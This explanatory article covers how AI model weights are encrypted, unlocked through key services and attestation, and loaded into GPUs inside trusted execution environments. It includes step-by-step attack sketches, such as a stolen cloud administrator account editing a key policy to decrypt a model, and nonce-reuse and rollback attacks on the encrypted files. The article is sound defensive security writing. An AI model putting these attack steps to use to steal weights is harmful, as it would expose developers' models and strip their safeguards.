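# How AI model weights are stored encrypted, unlocked and loaded onto accelerators

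## The path from storage to accelerator, and who could read the weights on it

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A company that serves a model stores its weights in files and copies them into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), or similar accelerator chips, each time it starts a server. The files can stay encrypted in storage, but the weights generally have to be decrypted for the accelerator to do arithmetic with them. They become readable somewhere between storage and the accelerator, and anyone who can reach them there can copy the model.

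### What a weight file holds and what a thief gains

A weight file is a long list of numbers arranged in matrices, with a short header that gives each matrix a name and a shape. Its size depends on how many numbers (parameters) the model has and how many bytes each one takes. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, an 8-bit number takes one, and a 4-bit number takes half a byte. Developers often convert weights to the smaller formats before deployment, usually with a minor loss of accuracy, according to *selecting an instance*, a hardware guide from the cloud company CoreWeave.

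Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a deployment guide from the open-source inference project vLLM, describes Kimi K2's weights as natively 8-bit, so they take up roughly one terabyte. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format and takes up 1.56 TB. The cloud company Hyperstack found that its weights were split across 96 files.

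Kimi K3's weights, which Moonshot publishes for anyone to download, show roughly what a thief could do with a copy of a closed model. On July 27, seven companies were already selling access to K3 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and AMD (2026) published a tested configuration for running it on one machine with eight of its accelerators. None of these companies had to repeat the training. Moonshot's license requires large providers to sign a separate agreement, but the files run just as well for someone who ignores this requirement.

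In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI labs from state attackers, described two harms of weight theft besides the lost investment. A thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. Thiergart considered the removal of safeguards much worse than the loss of intellectual property. A company that serves a model over the internet can block an abusive customer, but it cannot recall a copied file.

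### Why the weights must be readable when the model runs

Owners protect weight files with symmetric encryption, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the data. With AES, the standard cipher, a 32-byte key turns a terabyte of readable weights (plaintext) into a terabyte of apparent noise (ciphertext). Someone who copies only the ciphertext cannot run the model. While the weights are in storage, the owner's main task is therefore to protect the key, which owners commonly encrypt with a second key.

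Weights protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted before a model can compute with them. Suppose one step of a model multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5, which should give 1. The encrypted form of 0.5 is an arbitrary-looking string of bits, and doubling it produces another string with no useful relation to 1. A model does billions of these multiplications for each word it produces, and each one needs the weight's true value.

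Homomorphic encryption is the exception, because its ciphers allow arithmetic on encrypted data and give the correct answer, still encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It sets the technique aside as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and so treats full decryption as a requirement.

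*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026) supports that judgment. It reports that a model that classifies DNA sequences took 1.86 hours on one accelerator to process a single encrypted input of 103 tokens. The model has 0.1 billion parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K2. Even at that size, the data owner's computer had to evaluate the functions that homomorphic encryption handles badly, and a version without that help ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU.

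Better engineering makes larger models possible. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that processes a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system is 4.51 times faster than an earlier method that took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware, so it takes about six minutes. Without encryption, the same GPU takes a fraction of a second.

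Both systems encrypt the user's input, but the provider computes with plaintext weights. Galanopoulos and colleagues explicitly make no claim of model confidentiality. Encrypting the weights too would probably slow the computation. Each block of their genomic model multiplies encrypted data by plaintext weights 159,744 times and multiplies two encrypted values 1,506 times. Only the second kind of multiplication requires an additional processing step, but the first would need it too if the weights were encrypted.

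The practical alternative is to make the weights readable only inside hardware that keeps everyone else out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that such hardware adds an overhead of under 7% for inference on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero on a 70-billion-parameter one. The other approach slows computation several hundredfold or more, which helps explain why deployments have chosen this hardware.

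### Hardware that shuts the operator out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The rest of the system, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones), cannot read its memory. On an ordinary server, an administrator can dump the inference program's memory, including the weights, to a file. If the program runs inside a TEE, the administrator gets ciphertext or an error instead. The hardware also disables debugging tools that could expose the memory in other ways.

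A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two technologies in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, provide the processor support. A cloud operator can still start, pause or delete a confidential VM, but a snapshot of its memory is useless without keys that stay inside the processor. Existing inference software can run in the VM largely as before. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this puts an entire operating system inside the protected area, where a flaw in any of its services could give an attacker a way in. The GPU is a separate device and needs its own protection.

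Private memory is of limited value if the wrong program is running in it. Measurement is a way to detect this. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the firmware, software or settings a machine started with. If an operator adds one line to the inference server so that it writes the decrypted weights to a shared disk, the altered program has a different fingerprint. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the same happens after a change to the bootloader, the kernel, the drivers or any policy-relevant setting, so even a routine update needs fresh approval before the machine can obtain production keys.

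Attestation lets someone outside the machine check these fingerprints. The hardware signs a report containing them, and the recipient compares them with approved values. For example, a model owner might approve software whose fingerprint begins with 7a3f. When a server in a rented data center sends a signed report containing that value, the owner's key service releases the key to it. The altered server from the previous example would report a different value, perhaps c019, and would not receive the key. Its operator could not substitute 7a3f, because the signing key is held in hardware. Attestation establishes that the approved software started, but if that software has a vulnerability, it will still pass the check.

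### The stages of the path

To illustrate where these protections apply, this example uses a 1 TB model (a trillion parameters at one byte each) served on a DGX B200, an NVIDIA server with eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB of GPU memory for the server, or 180 GB per GPU. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), a benchmarking study, reports 183,359 MiB for each B200, which is 179 GiB in binary units or 192 GB in decimal units. Divided evenly, the weights take up 125 GB on each GPU, leaving at least 55 GB for the working data of requests in progress.

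The weights of this model travel as follows:

1. Object storage. The files rest as ciphertext in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. Anyone with read permission can copy them, and a patient thief may keep the copy in case the key leaks or the cipher fails years later.
2. Network. The server downloads the files. One of the machine's storage network cards carries up to 400 gigabits per second, so the transfer takes at least 20 seconds. An eavesdropper obtains only ciphertext, provided that nobody has decrypted the files before sending them.
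3. Local disk. The server may keep a copy so that it can restart without another download. The DGX B200 has eight cache disks of 3.84 TB each, enough for about thirty copies of the model.
4. Host memory. This is the main memory of the server's CPU, 2 TB in the example. Software on the server usually decrypts the weights here. On a machine without a TEE, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them.
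5. Link to the GPU. The weights cross from host memory to the GPUs, 125 GB to each. If the CPU and GPU do not encrypt this traffic, a device on the connection could record it.
6. Accelerator memory. The weights remain here in plaintext for as long as the model serves requests, which may be weeks.
7. Unloading. The operator stops the model or replaces it with another. Weight data can persist in memory or on disk until something erases or overwrites it.

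The encrypted files can also travel inside the virtual machine's own disk image, or the server can read them from encrypted storage without a local copy. NVIDIA's published design for running proprietary models on customers' premises, described in its *Architecture Summary*, keeps the weights encrypted until attestation succeeds. The virtual machine receives the key only after that, and the plaintext stays within protected CPU and GPU memory. Any component that can read the plaintext weights must be inside the attested boundary.

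*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks confidential computing (computing inside TEEs) as its fourth most important priority. It cautions that running the model in a secure enclave covers only part of the problem. It also calls for protecting weights in accelerator memory, and for equivalent safeguards when a developer fine-tunes the model after its initial training.

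### The parties and the attackers

The model's owner often does not own the machines along this path. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the same design explains that AI developers prefer to keep their weights in-house and sell access over the internet, while many corporate customers want to process sensitive data only on computers they control. A developer that sends its model to a customer has to worry about the customer's administrators, and a customer that sends its data to the developer has to worry about the developer's.

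NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven roles, including software suppliers and end users. Four of them matter most for the weights.

| Party | What it controls | What it should not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights, the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's stored data and operational logs |
| Infrastructure operator | Servers, host firmware, storage and networks | Readable weights, model keys or the memory of the running model |
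| Key holder | The key service and the enforcement of its release policy | Administrative access to the servers, by default |
| Customer | The inputs, the approved users and the rules on logging | Readable weights or model keys |

One organization may fill several of these roles. A bank that runs a developer's model in its own data center is both customer and operator. A developer that rents GPUs from a cloud company and stores its keys there makes that company both operator and key holder, so the separation in the table depends on the cloud company's internal controls.

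Attackers may also come from inside these organizations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a stolen administrator account at a model owner that uses Amazon's cloud. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them and edits the key's access policy. The thief then uses the key service to decrypt the weights, without breaking the cipher or accessing a GPU.

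A malicious insider may not need to steal an account, because an employee of the operator may have access to the servers, and an employee of the key holder may be able to change the release policy. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of keeping the weights from the owner's own staff, starting with the first stage of training.

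TEEs are designed mainly to protect against a compromised host, where an attacker has taken over the server's operating system or hypervisor. The standard assumption is that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the network and the storage buckets. Confidential computing protects the secrecy of the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will stay up, because the attacker can still switch the machine off.

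Someone with physical access has other ways to read the weights, such as a cold boot attack, which involves cutting the power and reading the data that remains in the memory chips. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from what its design protects against, along with side channels (indirect clues such as timing) and a compromised key-release administrator. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, recommends TEEs with protection against physical attack at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed theft. NVIDIA's design as documented does not meet this recommendation, which applies to the models whose theft would do the most harm.

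## Encrypting the weight files

The owner of a finished set of weights needs to store them where servers can download them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the machines that will decrypt them. This is safe only if the owner follows a few rules that are easy to break by accident, and if no readable copy exists elsewhere.

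### From weight files to ciphertext

The two-key arrangement that owners commonly use is called envelope encryption. For the 1 TB model from the earlier example, it works as follows:

1. Generate a data key. A random number generator produces 32 bytes, which will encrypt the weights of this version of the model and nothing else.
2. Split the files into chunks of, for example, 16 MiB each.
3. Encrypt each chunk with AES-GCM. This mode of the AES cipher takes the data key, the chunk and a 12-byte nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key). It returns ciphertext of the same length and a 16-byte tag. Decryption software recomputes the tag and rejects the chunk if even one bit has changed.
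4. Wrap the data key. A key management service (KMS) encrypts the 32 bytes with a wrapping key that never leaves the service.
5. Store the wrapped key beside the ciphertext. Someone who copies the whole storage bucket gets both, but needs the KMS to unwrap the key.
6. Sign the manifest. This is a list of the files, their chunks and tags, and the version of the model. The owner signs it with a private key, and servers check the signature with the matching public key.

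The KMS handles only the 32-byte data key, not the terabyte of weights, so replacing the wrapping key takes little work. The KMS unwraps the data key and wraps it again with the new key, without changing the ciphertext. If the data key leaks, the owner has to re-encrypt the model with a new one, but a thief can still use the leaked key to decrypt any ciphertext already copied. The nonces and tags add 28 bytes per chunk, or less than 2 MB for the whole model.

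The owner signs the manifest because the tags only detect changes made by someone without the data key. Every server that runs the model receives that key, so an attacker who takes over one server could alter a chunk, compute a matching tag, and put the modified model into storage for the other servers to load. The attacker cannot produce a valid manifest for the modified model, because the private signing key stays with the owner.

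### The limits of AES-GCM

NIST, the US standards agency, specified GCM in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007). GCM uses AES to generate a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bits. For each 16-byte block of keystream, AES encrypts the 12-byte nonce followed by a 4-byte counter. GCM then combines the keystream with the plaintext by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. XORing the ciphertext with the same keystream restores the plaintext.

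GCM allows at most 2^32 − 2 blocks in one message because its 4-byte counter has only 2^32 possible values, and the keystream would start to repeat if the counter ran past the last one. The limit is 68,719,476,704 bytes, or just under 64 GiB. A 1 TB model is 14.6 times as large, so it needs at least 15 messages. *Struct Gcm*, a page on docs.rs, documents a software library that enforces the limit. *cipher*, a patch on GitLab, adds it to a library that previously accepted longer inputs.

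Splitting the model into fifteen very large messages would be allowed but awkward, because software should not act on decrypted data until it has checked the tag, which requires processing the whole message. It would have to hold up to 64 GiB of unverified weights in memory. With 16 MiB chunks, the model needs about 59,600 messages, or about 7,450 for each of the eight GPUs. Many processor cores can decrypt different chunks at the same time, and a server that receives a damaged chunk can download only that chunk again.

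Every chunk encrypted with the same key needs a different nonce, because two chunks that share a key and nonce also share a keystream. Suppose one byte of that keystream is 10110010. XORing it with the plaintext byte 00001111 gives the ciphertext byte 10111101, and XORing it with 01010101 in the other chunk gives 11100111. If a thief XORs the two ciphertext bytes, the keystream cancels out and leaves 01011010, the XOR of the two plaintext bytes. A thief who knows one plaintext can then compute the other.

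An ordinary scripting mistake could cause this with weight files. For example, a release script might use the same data key for every version of a model and number the nonces from zero each time. Chunk 5 of version 1 would then have the same keystream as chunk 5 of version 2. If the owner later published version 1, anyone with both sets of ciphertext could recover the keystream and read version 2.

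Reusing a nonce also breaks GCM's authentication tags. GCM computes a tag by treating the blocks of ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluating it at a secret point derived from the key, and XORing the result with a mask that depends on the nonce. Two messages with the same key and nonce have the same mask, so XORing their tags cancels it and leaves a polynomial equation whose only unknown is the secret point. An attacker who solves it can forge tags for other chunks encrypted with that key.

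Many systems choose nonces at random, relying on the number of possible values to make a repeat very unlikely. For n messages, the chance of at least one repeat among 12-byte nonces is about n²/2^97. The specification allows at most 2^32 messages per key with random nonces, which gives a chance of about one in 8.6 billion. For the 59,600 chunks of the 1 TB model, the chance is about one in 45 billion billion. An owner could encrypt the whole model about 72,000 times with the same key before reaching the limit.

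It is simpler to generate a new data key for every version of the model and number the chunks from zero. The numbers then repeat under the same key only through a software error, such as restarting an interrupted job on changed files. According to its documentation on docs.rs, the encryption library keeps no record of past nonces, so the calling program has to ensure that they are unique.

NIST has decided to revise the GCM specification to remove tags shorter than 96 bits and clarify how to construct nonces. It has also asked for comments on GCM variants for very high volumes of data. One would use a future cipher with 256-bit blocks, and another would derive a new key from part of the nonce. Weight files are far enough below the current limits that they need neither.

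### Reordered, missing and outdated chunks

A tag covers only its own chunk, so an attacker who can write to the storage bucket could swap chunks 7 and 8, along with their nonces and tags, and both would still pass the check. To detect a swap, the owner can put the model's name, version and chunk number in GCM's additional authenticated data, which the tag covers but the cipher does not encrypt. The loading software checks each tag against the name, version and number of the chunk it requested, so if it requests chunk 7 and receives chunk 8, the check fails.

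The loader cannot tell from chunk numbers alone that the end of a file is missing. If an attacker deletes the last hundred chunks, the remaining ones are still genuine and in the right place. The signed manifest contains the total number of chunks, so the loader can compare it with the number received. If a model is split across many files, one manifest has to cover all of them. If the owner signed each file separately, an attacker could combine 95 files from the new version with one from the old, and every signature would still be valid.

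Rollback is harder to detect. The attacker replaces the entire package with an older version, perhaps because its safeguards are weaker. The chunks, the wrapped key and the signature are all genuine, so every check of the package itself passes. The loader needs a separate source of information about which version is current. The owner can put a minimum version number in the approved server software, or block the KMS from unwrapping the data keys of withdrawn versions.

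### Encryption by the storage service

Cloud storage services generally offer to encrypt each file as they write it to disk and decrypt it when someone with permission asks to read it. This protects against someone who steals a disk from the data center or buys one that the operator failed to erase. It does little against someone with a stolen password, because the service decrypts the files for any account with read access.

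Suppose an engineer's read-only storage credentials leak. If the owner relied on the storage service for encryption, the thief can download 1 TB of working weights. If the owner encrypted the files before uploading them, the thief gets only ciphertext and a wrapped key, and still needs the KMS to unwrap the key before decrypting the weights.

Some storage services let the owner choose which KMS key encrypts the files, and then check that a reader has permission to use that key as well as permission to read the file. This stops the thief in the example, but the service still handles the plaintext and sends it to any reader who has both permissions. An owner who does not want to trust the storage company has to encrypt the files before uploading them. Owners can use both methods, since a storage service can encrypt ciphertext like any other file.

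Encrypting before upload means more work for the owner, who has to run the encryption and maintain the manifest. The inference software must also be able to decrypt the files, and how much of it has to change depends on how they are packaged.

### Encrypted tensor files

Many developers publish weights in Safetensors, a file format from the AI company Hugging Face. Its readable header lists the name, shape and position of each matrix, or tensor. Inference software reads the header and then loads only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would hide the header, so the software would have to decrypt everything before it could find the tensors it needs.

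*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) extends the format to avoid this problem. The software encrypts each tensor with AES-GCM under its own random data key. A master key then encrypts, or wraps, the data keys. The nonces, tags and wrapped keys go into the header, so the encrypted tensors keep their original sizes and positions. This adds about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 707 tensors.

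The header also contains the conditions for using the model, written in a policy language called Rego. The loader checks some of them locally, and a key broker checks others before it releases the master key. A digital signature covers the entire header, including the tags and positions, so an attacker cannot reorder or replace tensors without invalidating the signature.

The design leaves some gaps. The header contains a reference to the key that the loader uses to check the signature. If the loader accepted any key referenced there, an attacker could sign a false header with their own key and put a reference to that key in it, so the loader needs a certificate or key that it already trusts. Zhu and colleagues do not describe a defense against rollback either. The header's version field identifies the file format, not the release of the model.

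Anyone who copies the file can read the tensor names and shapes in its header, which reveal much of the model's architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the architecture as confidential along with the weights. An owner who wants to keep the architecture secret would have to encrypt the header too, and would lose the compatibility that the format was designed to provide.

Zhu and colleagues tested their software on six models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how long vLLM took to load each model.

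| Model | Plain Safetensors | Encrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 6 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 s | 5.7 s | 10 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 s | 11.9 s | 11 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 16 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 20 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 15 times |

The paper's text gives an average slowdown of about eight times, but these measurements average about thirteen. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, the largest model took 107.7 seconds to load instead of 21.2. Once loaded, the models ran at practically the same speed as those loaded from plain files, because decryption happens only once. The 32-billion-parameter model produced 42.9 tokens per second in vLLM, compared with 43.1 from the plain file.

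Decryption accounts for only a small part of the delay. Zhu and colleagues found that a tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds to load. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of that time, converting the result into a Python object took 41%, and decryption took 13.5%. A 1 TB model would take about three minutes at the speed of the decryption step alone, but nearly half an hour at the speed of the whole process for the largest model. The software is a proof of concept, and its developers plan to remove some of the copying.

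The plain files also had an advantage in this comparison, probably because they were already in the test machine's memory from earlier runs. The machine stored its models on a single hard disk, and no hard disk can read the largest model, about 65 GB, in 7.6 seconds. A server that has to fetch the weights over a network would take longer to load both versions, so encryption would make a smaller relative difference.

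CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in the 8-billion-parameter model increased its save time by about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest protecting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. They measured the savings in time and memory, but not how easily someone could rebuild a useful model from the readable 90%. An owner who trained a model from scratch has little reason to take that risk to save a few minutes.

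### Encrypted images and disk volumes

Owners can also encrypt a larger package that contains the weight files. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes using container images, the standard packages for distributing cloud software. The model's provider encrypts and signs the image before publishing it. A server that has passed attestation downloads the image, receives the private key, and decrypts the image inside the protected memory of a trusted execution environment. Red Hat is developing the design with the open-source project Tinfoil, but has published no measurements and does not offer the design as a supported product.

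This approach is convenient because companies already have registries to store container images and tools to deploy them. But these tools treat an image as a stack of large layers, and a server generally has to download and unpack a full layer before it can use any file inside. This is slow when the layer holds hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

A third option is to store the weights on an encrypted disk volume. NVIDIA's reference design allows this, since its virtual machine can either mount encrypted model files or download them. The operating system inside the virtual machine decrypts each part of the disk as the inference software reads it, so the software works without changes, as it would with ordinary files.

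Disk encryption usually doesn't detect tampering, as GCM does. Its standard mode, AES-XTS, produces ciphertext the same length as the plaintext, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. If an attacker changes a few bits on the disk, the server decrypts them into random numbers and loads these as weights without reporting an error. The owner can prevent this by computing a tree of hashes over the finished volume and signing the top hash.

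| Packaging | Who decrypts | How it detects changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted tensor files | The model loader | A tag for each tensor and a signed header | The loader needs new code, and the header may reveal the architecture |
| Encrypted container image | The container software | A signature on the image | Servers usually unpack whole layers |
| Encrypted disk volume | The operating system | A separate, signed tree of hashes | Standard disk encryption has no tags |

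Tensor files seem best for the 1 TB model because eight GPUs can each load their own share. An encrypted volume is easier to adopt if the inference software cannot be changed. In each case, the owner can generate the data key and encrypt the weights before they reach anyone else's storage.

### Stealing ciphertext to decrypt later

Attackers can steal ciphertext and keep it until the cipher can be broken, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned in December that adversaries already collect encrypted information for this purpose. It advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks from both conventional and quantum computers.

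AES with a 32-byte key is unlikely to be the point of failure, since even the best known general quantum attack would need about 2^128 steps to find the key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found a new attack on a weakened version of AES with fewer rounds, the cipher's repeated scrambling steps. The attack applies to seven rounds of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full AES-128 has ten rounds, and the version with a 32-byte key has fourteen.

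The wrapped key may be easier to attack than the encrypted weights, and the thief probably has a copy because it is stored beside them. If a KMS wraps the data key with another AES key, the thief faces the same cipher again. But some systems wrap it with a recipient's public key, so that only the matching private key can unwrap it. Common public-key methods rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break both.

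AI may have made this problem more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

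Outside specialists have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who was briefed on the matter and points to both RSA and elliptic curves. None of them suggests AES is affected.

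An owner who wraps data keys with a public key can guard against quantum attacks by switching to ML-KEM, the NIST post-quantum standard for establishing a shared secret, and encrypting the data key with that secret. This adds about 1.6 KB to a 1 TB package. The connection over which a server receives the data key needs the same protection, because an eavesdropper can record the traffic and try to decrypt it later. Switching doesn't protect packages that a thief has already copied, which is a reason to switch before anyone demonstrates an attack.

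Signatures are less urgent, because breaking one does not reveal any weights. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can use the forgeries only against software that still accepts the old algorithm. CryptoTensors signed its test files with Ed25519, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. Ed25519 belongs to a family of algorithms on the NSA's list of items to look for, although *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) cautions that this alone does not mean it is insecure. An owner can replace such a signature by signing the manifest again, without changing the encrypted weights.

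### The unencrypted original

Encrypting the weights for deployment protects only the encrypted copy. If the model is trained on ordinary machines, the finished weights first exist as plaintext in the owner's storage, and that plaintext remains after encryption. A thief who can read the training cluster can take it without the data key, the KMS or the servers that run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise owners to harden the machines that train and encrypt the model, and to destroy the plaintext as soon as the encrypted version is ready. Alternatively, they suggest training and encrypting the model inside a trusted execution environment, so that the weights are never readable outside it.

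Destroying the plaintext requires deleting more than one set of files. Training programs save checkpoints at regular intervals, and the last few may be almost as good as the finished model. If the owner converted 16-bit weights to 8-bit ones for deployment, the cluster also holds a 2 TB original that is at least as useful to a thief as the 1 TB version. Backups and the machines of teams that tested the model may hold other copies. Some storage services also keep earlier versions of a file after a user deletes it.

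Most owners will want to keep one full copy so they can continue training the model. They can encrypt it the same way, but with a separate data key that no production server has permission to unwrap.

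## Who holds the key

The 32-byte data key is stored wrapped beside the ciphertext, so the model's safety depends on the wrapping key. Anyone who can use the wrapping key can read the model, even if they never see the key itself.

### How a key service unwraps the data key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without exporting them. Outside China, Amazon Web Services (AWS) generates its customers' wrapping keys in HSMs that meet the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such devices. An HSM encrypts each wrapping key with a key of its own before AWS stores it, so no readable copy exists outside the device.

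The key management service (KMS) decides who may use the keys in the HSMs. When a server loads the 1 TB model, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The server sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, with credentials that identify the server.
2. The KMS looks up the policy for the wrapping key, which lists who may use it and for what.
3. If the policy allows the request, an HSM unwraps the data key.
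4. The KMS returns the 32-byte data key over an encrypted connection and logs the request.
5. The server decrypts the weights.

AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describes the same exchange for encrypted disks. The server's hardware receives the plaintext data key and keeps it in memory while the disk is attached. The HSM protects only the wrapping key, because the data key leaves the KMS every time a server starts. A thief who gets one request approved can decrypt the whole model without making another.

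Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a KMS, decrypting a model requires permission under a policy rather than knowledge of a key. This lets the owner authorize a new server without copying a long-lived secret to it, and see in the log which servers requested the key.

But permission depends on credentials, which can also leak. RAND (2024) cites dozens of administrator access keys for Amazon's cloud, belonging to companies and universities, that turned up in public Python packages. A thief with such a credential may be able to decrypt a model without learning the wrapping key.

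An owner who uses a cloud KMS also relies on the provider's staff. AWS gives each KMS operator a hardware token to authenticate their actions. For a related service that holds payment keys, AWS's *Design goals* require several employees to take part in administering an HSM and give none of them access to its main keys. Campagna, Cohen and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that the protocol for managing the top-level keys in AWS's KMS is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof is good evidence about that protocol, but it doesn't cover mistakes in a customer's policy, and the HSM will unwrap a key for a thief if the policy allows it.

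### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS. In all three, the software that serves the model must be able to decrypt the weights. The table shows who else could decrypt them in each case.

| Placement | Who else could decrypt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the owner's account | Anyone the policy allows, anyone who can edit the policy, and the provider | The owner has to trust both the provider and its own cloud account |
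| A KMS run by the owner | The owner's KMS administrators, and anyone who takes over the machine it runs on | The owner has to build and secure it |
| A KMS inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs the model | Anyone who can break into the TEE or get malicious code approved for it | The key has to survive restarts |

The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient choice. Some of these services can already restrict decryption to an approved TEE, so the owner has little to build. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider that the provider effectively has access to the key, since it controls both the data center and the network. Even if wrapping keys never leave the HSMs in plaintext, as AWS says of its own, a dishonest provider would obtain the data key if it could get an HSM to unwrap it.

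The owner can run its own KMS, either on its premises or with a different cloud company. A thief who controls the account where the model runs then can't change the key policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy, which seems too strong, because the owner's KMS also has a policy and people who can edit it. The owner's servers must also reach this KMS over an outside network, and the KMS must check evidence from the TEE correctly, because an error could release the key to a fake server.

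Owners can buy such a service instead of building one. Fortanix sells a key manager that keeps a non-exportable key in an HSM, either on the customer's premises or as a hosted service, and releases keys only after checking the server's CPU and GPU. With the hosted version, the owner also has to trust Fortanix. With the on-premises version, the owner has to decide who installs it. If a bank runs a developer's model in its own data center and also administers the key manager, the developer has given its customer control of the key.

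With a KMS inside the TEE, the encryption key is created in protected memory and never leaves it, and administrators have no outside policy to edit. But some TEEs based on virtual machines have no persistent storage, so the key is lost when the machine restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one TEE running permanently and storing the key in its encrypted memory, though they warn that this complicates the engineering.

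If the owner trained the model outside the TEE, the TEE must receive the weights in plaintext or under some other key, and a thief could attack that transfer. A second server can't read ciphertext made with the first server's key, so the first TEE would have to share its key with the second, or the owner would have to encrypt another terabyte-sized copy of the weights.

### The policy-edit attack

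The stolen administrator account from the first section shows why permission to edit a policy matters as much as permission to decrypt. Suppose the owner of the 1 TB model stores the ciphertext and the wrapping key in the same AWS account. The key's policy lets only the approved inference server decrypt, and lets administrators manage the key. A thief tricks one administrator into giving up a password and a login code, and then does the following:

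1. The thief searches the account's storage buckets, finds the encrypted model and identifies the wrapping key that protects it.
2. A request to unwrap the data key fails, because the policy allows only the inference server.
3. The thief adds a line to the policy that gives the stolen account permission to decrypt.
4. The same request now succeeds, and the KMS returns the 32-byte data key.
5. The thief deletes the added line, so the policy looks normal again.
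6. The thief downloads the ciphertext and decrypts it on another computer.

Changing the policy and unwrapping the key could take less than a minute. The download takes more than two hours over a one-gigabit connection, so it is probably the easiest part of the attack to notice. A strict rule about which software may receive the key doesn't stop the attack, because the thief changes the rule.

The thief may not need step 3. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a policy may contain a forgotten rule that allows decryption outside the TEE. RAND's experts also raised concerns about "break glass" access, which gives a few people every relevant encryption key for emergencies or legal compliance. Some of these people work in legal departments and may be easier to fool than engineers.

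### Defenses against the edit

The simplest defense is to put the ciphertext and the wrapping key in separate accounts with different administrators. Thieves who take over only the storage account get a terabyte of ciphertext and a wrapped key they can't unwrap. Taking over only the key account lets them change the key's policy but gives them nothing to decrypt. The separation doesn't help if one person controls both accounts, as a company's most senior cloud administrators often do.

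The owner can also require several people to approve any change to the policy, but the KMS itself has to enforce this. If only the company's review software enforces the rule, a thief with administrator credentials can bypass that software and send the change directly to the KMS. For software that can access the weights, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change and applying it, so that an attacker with several employees' devices can't propose and approve it overnight. The same delay would help protect key policies.

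A stronger version splits the data key itself. If one byte of the key is 10110010, the owner picks a random byte, say 01101100, as the first share and XORs the two to get the second share, 11011110. Either share alone is a random number that reveals nothing about the key, and XORing the shares gives the key back. If the cloud KMS wraps one share and the owner's own KMS wraps the other, the thief in the example gets only one of the two shares. The server should combine the shares inside its TEE, because whoever combines them has the whole key.

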